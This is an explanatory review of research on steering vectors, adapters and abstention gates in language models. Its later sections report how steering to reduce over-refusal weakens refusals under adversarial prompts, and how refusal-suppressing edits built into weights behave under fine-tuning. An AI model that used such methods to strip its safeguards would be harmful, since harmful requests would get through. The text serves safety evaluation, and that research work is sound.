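A setting that works on one set of questions may fail on another. In the most direct comparison so far, a LoRA adapter was better than a fixed direction at judging whether a passage contained the answer to a question when the questions were of the kind it had trained on, but much worse on other datasets. Interventions can also interfere with each other, since one that improves a model's answers can make its activations harder for a gate to read. Steering can weaken refusals of harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can undo steering that developers have built into the weights. Coverage, precision and refusals therefore need to be measured again after every change.

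### A direction, an activation editor and an adapter

*You Only Pass Once* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind RLSR) tests three methods on the same task, deciding whether a passage contains enough information to answer a question. The paper uses four datasets, each with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. SQuAD 2.0 asks about Wikipedia passages, and RepLiQA asks about texts that models have not seen before. The other two are curated and full versions of MuSiQue, the multi-passage test.

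The model read a passage and a question, then had to reply "1" if the passage was sufficient and "2" if it was not. As a baseline, Luo and colleagues simply took the reply that the unmodified model preferred. Qwen2.5 7B was right 71.3% of the time. They compared this with:

- **A direction.** Luo and colleagues built it as a difference of means and read it against a threshold, as Lavi and colleagues had done.
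- **An activation editor.** This small trained network reads the activations at three layers and adds a vector that depends on what it reads. (Luo and colleagues call it a probe, but the probes described so far only read activations.)
- **A rank-3 LoRA adapter.** Like the editor, it learned from labelled examples to make the model give the right reply.

They built each method on 2,000 questions from one dataset and tested it on 2,000 new questions from each of the four. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B:

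| Method | Accuracy on the same dataset | Accuracy on other datasets | Difference from the baseline on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 82.5% | 80.2% | +8.9 points |
| Activation editor | 84.2% | 67.8% | −3.4 points |
| LoRA adapter | 91.2% | 68.9% | −2.3 points |

On a new dataset, the trained adapter was on average slightly worse than just asking the model. The ranking reversed in the same way in Mistral 7B and two smaller Qwen models, although the adapter stayed two to three points above the baseline in the smaller models.

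Training data strongly affected how well an adapter worked on other datasets. An adapter trained on RepLiQA was 99.7% accurate on that dataset but averaged only 63% on the other three. One trained on the full version of MuSiQue was 82% accurate on MuSiQue and averaged 81% on the others. RepLiQA's unanswerable questions may have some easily learned feature that the other datasets lack. If so, near-perfect accuracy on the training dataset would be a warning sign that an adapter might do poorly on others.

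### How much of the gap comes from the threshold?

The direction had an advantage in this comparison because Luo and colleagues reset its threshold for each new dataset, using the median score of 800 questions from that dataset. This requires no labels, but it works only because exactly half of the questions were unanswerable. If 20 out of 100 questions were unanswerable, a threshold at the median would flag 50, so it would wrongly flag at least 30 answerable questions and its accuracy could not exceed 70%.

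The editor and the adapter may have lost some accuracy because they kept the cutoff they had learned in training. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues trained an editor to choose between two answers and abstaining, then tested it on other tasks. Resetting its abstention threshold, again using the known share of unanswerable questions, raised accuracy from 68.2% to 74.4% in one case and from 73.3% to 81.0% in another. If the LoRA adapter gained as much, it would reach about 75% to 77% on other datasets, still below the direction's 80%. The comparison reports accuracy rather than AUROC, so it doesn't show how well the adapter still ranked the questions.

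Another of their tests is fairer because both methods had their thresholds reset in the same way. It compared the direction with a small classifier that also only reads activations but is trained on labels. The score counts right answers to answerable questions and abstentions on unanswerable ones. When both methods were built on three datasets and tested on the fourth, the direction scored 82.7% on SQuAD 2.0 and 72.1% on RepLiQA, while the classifier scored 79.7% and 68.7%. They tied on the curated MuSiQue. When each was built and tested on the same dataset, the classifier did as well or slightly better. Flexible training seems to pick up clues specific to a dataset, whether or not it changes the model's weights.

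In all these tests, Luo and colleagues only read the direction. They briefly added it to the activations to make the model abstain, but only to choose which layer to read. Their results therefore support using a vector as the score for an outer gate, but they don't show that steering transfers better than an adapter. Reading a direction and steering with it can give very different results. Lavi and colleagues' direction, for example, detected unanswerable questions well but steered indiscriminately.

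Reading a direction doesn't always transfer to other datasets either. Luo and colleagues also built directions on five datasets, including two reasoning tasks, and scored each direction on the other four. The average AUROC was .88 in the 7B model but .74 in the 1.5B model, where the lowest score was .465, slightly below chance.

### When better answers spoil the gate

A developer might use one intervention to improve a model's answers and a direction to decide which answers to release. Luo and colleagues tried this on αNLI, a task where the model picks the more plausible of two explanations for a pair of observations. They made some questions unanswerable by replacing both observations with unrelated text. An activation editor trained on this task raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 1.5B from 50.8% to 72.5%, but its edits also made the direction worse at recognising unanswerable questions.

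Other interventions did more damage. The table gives the direction's AUROC on αNLI and on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose how a text continues. None of the methods was trained on HellaSwag. LoFiT is the closest of the four to ordinary steering because it adds fixed vectors inside selected attention heads, while LoReFT rewrites a low-rank part of the activations.

| Intervention in the 1.5B model | αNLI | αNLI, after repair | HellaSwag | HellaSwag, after repair |
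|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .962 | – | .919 | – |
| Activation editor | .913 | .944 | .836 | .888 |
| LoFiT | .784 | .947 | .751 | .872 |
| LoReFT | .730 | .971 | .738 | .892 |
| LoRA adapter | .811 | .962 | .784 | .888 |

Moving the threshold can't reverse a fall in AUROC, because AUROC falls only when the scores move by different amounts. Even LoFiT's fixed vectors move the scores by different amounts, because the layers between the vectors and the gate are nonlinear.

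The repair is a small network, which Luo and colleagues call a map. It estimates what the activation would have been without the intervention:

M(h) = h + U·f(V·h)

Here V reduces the activation to 64 numbers, f is a nonlinear function and U expands the result to full width. U starts at zero, so at first the map changes nothing. Training runs the model on each question with and without the intervention and minimises

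‖M(h_on) − h_off‖²

Fitting the map M needs no labels, because its target is the model's own unmodified activation. The gate then uses d·M(h_on) as its score, where d is the direction, while the model still answers using the modified activations. With the editor, AUROC on HellaSwag fell from .919 to .836, and the map raised it to .888, recovering 63% of the loss.

Running the model twice avoids the problem altogether but doubles the computation. The gate uses the unmodified run, and the answer comes from the modified one. On αNLI, the 1.5B model with the editor answered correctly or rightly abstained in 69.8% of cases without the map and 75.3% with it. Two runs also gave 75.3%.

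Interference was weaker in larger models. On αNLI, a LoRA adapter in the 3B model did not lower the direction's AUROC, and the editor in the 7B model slightly raised it. Adding the map to the 7B model reduced the share of cases the model handled correctly from 88.0% to 85.8%, so a developer should check for interference before trying to repair it. A new intervention also needs its own map. When Luo and colleagues reused the editor's map for the LoRA adapter in the 1.5B model, AUROC on αNLI rose from .811 to .895, while a map trained on the adapter raised it to .962.

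### Does steering weaken refusals?

Models also decline harmful requests, and steering can affect those refusals. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied steering to reduce over-refusal, declining harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They applied five methods to four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. To preserve proper refusals, they included examples of them when building the vectors.

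These results are for vectors built from differences of means. The safety scores run from 0 to 1 and come from a separate model that rates how harmful the replies are. The adversarial prompts wrap a harmful request in text designed to get past the model's safeguards.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety under adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | .97 → .93 | .55 → .27 |
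| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | .88 → .86 | .60 → .44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | .95 → .87 | .92 → .77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | .92 → .96 | .60 → .44 |

The models' scores on tests of general knowledge and maths did not change significantly, but safety under adversarial prompts fell by .05 to .30 in all 20 combinations of model and method. A developer who checked only those tests and plain harmful requests would have seen little wrong in most of the models. Goyal and Daumé found that the adversarial text makes the activations of harmful requests resemble those of harmless ones, so pushing a model to comply with harmless requests also pushes it to comply with the harmful ones.

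They found a similar pattern when they steered models to rely on a supplied passage over their own memory. The models still answered well when there was no passage, but they made more mistakes when the passage was irrelevant or misleading.

In an earlier paper, *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 7B towards refusing harmful requests. They found that a vector strong enough to improve safety also made the model's ordinary replies worse. They then trained a LoRA adapter to make the steered model respond to ordinary requests as the unsteered one would. With their best version, steering cut successful attacks by 44%, while the quality score for ordinary replies fell by only 1.5%. This worked because the adversarial prompts looked unlike the ordinary requests used in training. Questions that a model can and can't answer look much more alike,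 so the same training might cancel most of the effect of an abstention vector.

### Refusing and not knowing

Saying "I don't know" is a different behaviour from refusing a harmful request, so Goyal and Daumé's results don't show that a model steered to answer more factual questions would become less safe. The risk depends on how much the two behaviours overlap inside the model, and studies have reached different conclusions. Itai and colleagues found little overlap between their directions for missing knowledge and harmful requests, though steering one behaviour still affected the other. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a dominant direction common to both kinds of refusal, with differences emerging mainly in the final layers. It also reports that what was learned from safety refusals carried over to knowledge-based ones better than the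 reverse.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including replies to incomplete requests and to questions without a definite answer. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of .4 to .6, and adding any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused. In Gemma 2 9B, the direction for questions without a definite answer raised refusals from 50% to 96% on requests the model should refuse and from 50% to 93% on harmless ones. The 50% starting points result from how they built the test. The choice of direction mostly affected the wording of the refusals. For example, one direction made the model express confusion and another made it cite the law. The steering was strong enough to leave little room for differences in refusal rates, so these results are weaker evidence about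 gentle steering.

Removing a direction was more selective. Without the safety direction, the model stopped refusing most harmful requests but still declined about 30% to 50% of incomplete, indeterminate or unsupported ones. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) likewise found that one direction controls safety refusals, while even five could not reliably control refusals that follow instructions in the prompt. Ignorance doesn't cause those instructed refusals either, but the result is a reason not to assume that findings about safety refusals apply to all refusals.

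Side effects can also make a model safer. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) added a hallucination vector to models during fine-tuning on data that encouraged hallucination. The vector made attacks on the models much less successful and changed refusals more than hallucination itself. This may be partly because the fine-tuning data weakened refusals and the vector counteracted that effect. Capability tests would not have shown the change.

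One precaution is to remove the part of a steering vector that points along the refusal direction, using the same subtraction that Kumaran used to separate stated confidence from answer probability. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that this consistently reduced the vectors' effect on safety but did not eliminate it. One of Goyal and Daumé's five methods makes a similar correction, but safety scores under adversarial prompts still fell by .09 to .25 with that method.

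### Does steering survive fine-tuning?

Developers can build some kinds of steering into a model's weights, so that it needs no extra step when it runs. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, did this by weakening a direction d, scaled to length one, in every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W' = W − a·d(dᵀW)

With a = 1, the matrix's output has no component along d. A smaller a only weakens that component, and changing the minus to a plus strengthens it. Adding a fixed vector is different because the added amount doesn't depend on the input, so it can't be built into the weight matrices.

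They used the method to suppress refusals and to make replies shorter in five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then fine-tuned all the weights on ordinary data:

| Average over five models | Original | Steered | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of replies when asked to be brief (tokens) | 108 | 61 | 69 | 59 |

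On average, the refusal edit lost 69% of its effect after supervised fine-tuning and 2% after reinforcement learning. The two kinds of training used different data, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning itself preserves the edit better. Only about 0.1% of the supervised examples contained a refusal, but this was apparently enough to restore much of the original behaviour. The edit for brevity kept more of its effect, and nothing in the same data specifically encouraged long replies. One model returned fully to its original refusal rate, while the most resistant model kept 56% of the edit's effect.

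Fine-tuning reversed less than 1% of the edit in every run, so the models must have recovered the behaviour in some other way. A developer therefore can't tell by inspecting the weights whether steering still works.

Glass and colleagues did not test abstention, but the same could happen to it, because fine-tuning data in which every question gets an answer would work against a built-in tendency to say "I don't know". They also did not test LoRA fine-tuning, which is more common in practice and which they expect to preserve the edit at least as well.

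They recommend keeping the vector separate where possible, so that developers can recompute it after fine-tuning. An old vector may still help somewhat in an updated model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) moved vectors trained to improve maths between versions of the same Qwen or Llama model, and in most cases they kept some of their benefit. Similarly, the confidence adapters still worked on later checkpoints, but less well than newly trained ones. In both cases, the old strength or scale may no longer give the same coverage or risk.

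### What to measure again

When the model, its adapters, its prompt or the questions it receives change, a developer should choose the threshold, strength or scale again on newly labelled questions, because any earlier guarantee covers only the old combination. In one test on SQuAD 2.0, Luo and colleagues chose which layer to read while the 1.5B model judged whether passages were sufficient, but then used the gate while the model answered questions. The system handled 56.2% of cases correctly, and this rose to 69.7% when they chose the layer and direction again with the answering prompt.

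Coverage is the easiest quantity to monitor because it needs no labels, and a sudden change in it is a useful warning. But steady coverage is weak evidence that the scores still rank questions well. For example, if a program keeps resetting the gate to the median score, coverage stays near 50% even if the ranking becomes useless.

Checking precision requires regularly grading a sample of answers. A gate that detects missing information can't guarantee precision, because the model may still get answerable questions wrong. With Qwen2.5 7B, adding the direction as a gate raised precision from 45.9% to 63.6% on RepLiQA but left it at 27.5% on the full MuSiQue, where the model could correctly answer only 7% of the answerable questions.

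Refusals need their own tests, with plain harmful requests, adversarial ones and harmless ones that sound dangerous. The overall rate at which a model declines can hide a serious change. Suppose a model declines 300 of 1,000 requests, 200 because it doesn't know the answer and 100 because the request is harmful. If an update changes these numbers to 250 and 50, the total is still 300, but the model now refuses only half as many harmful requests.
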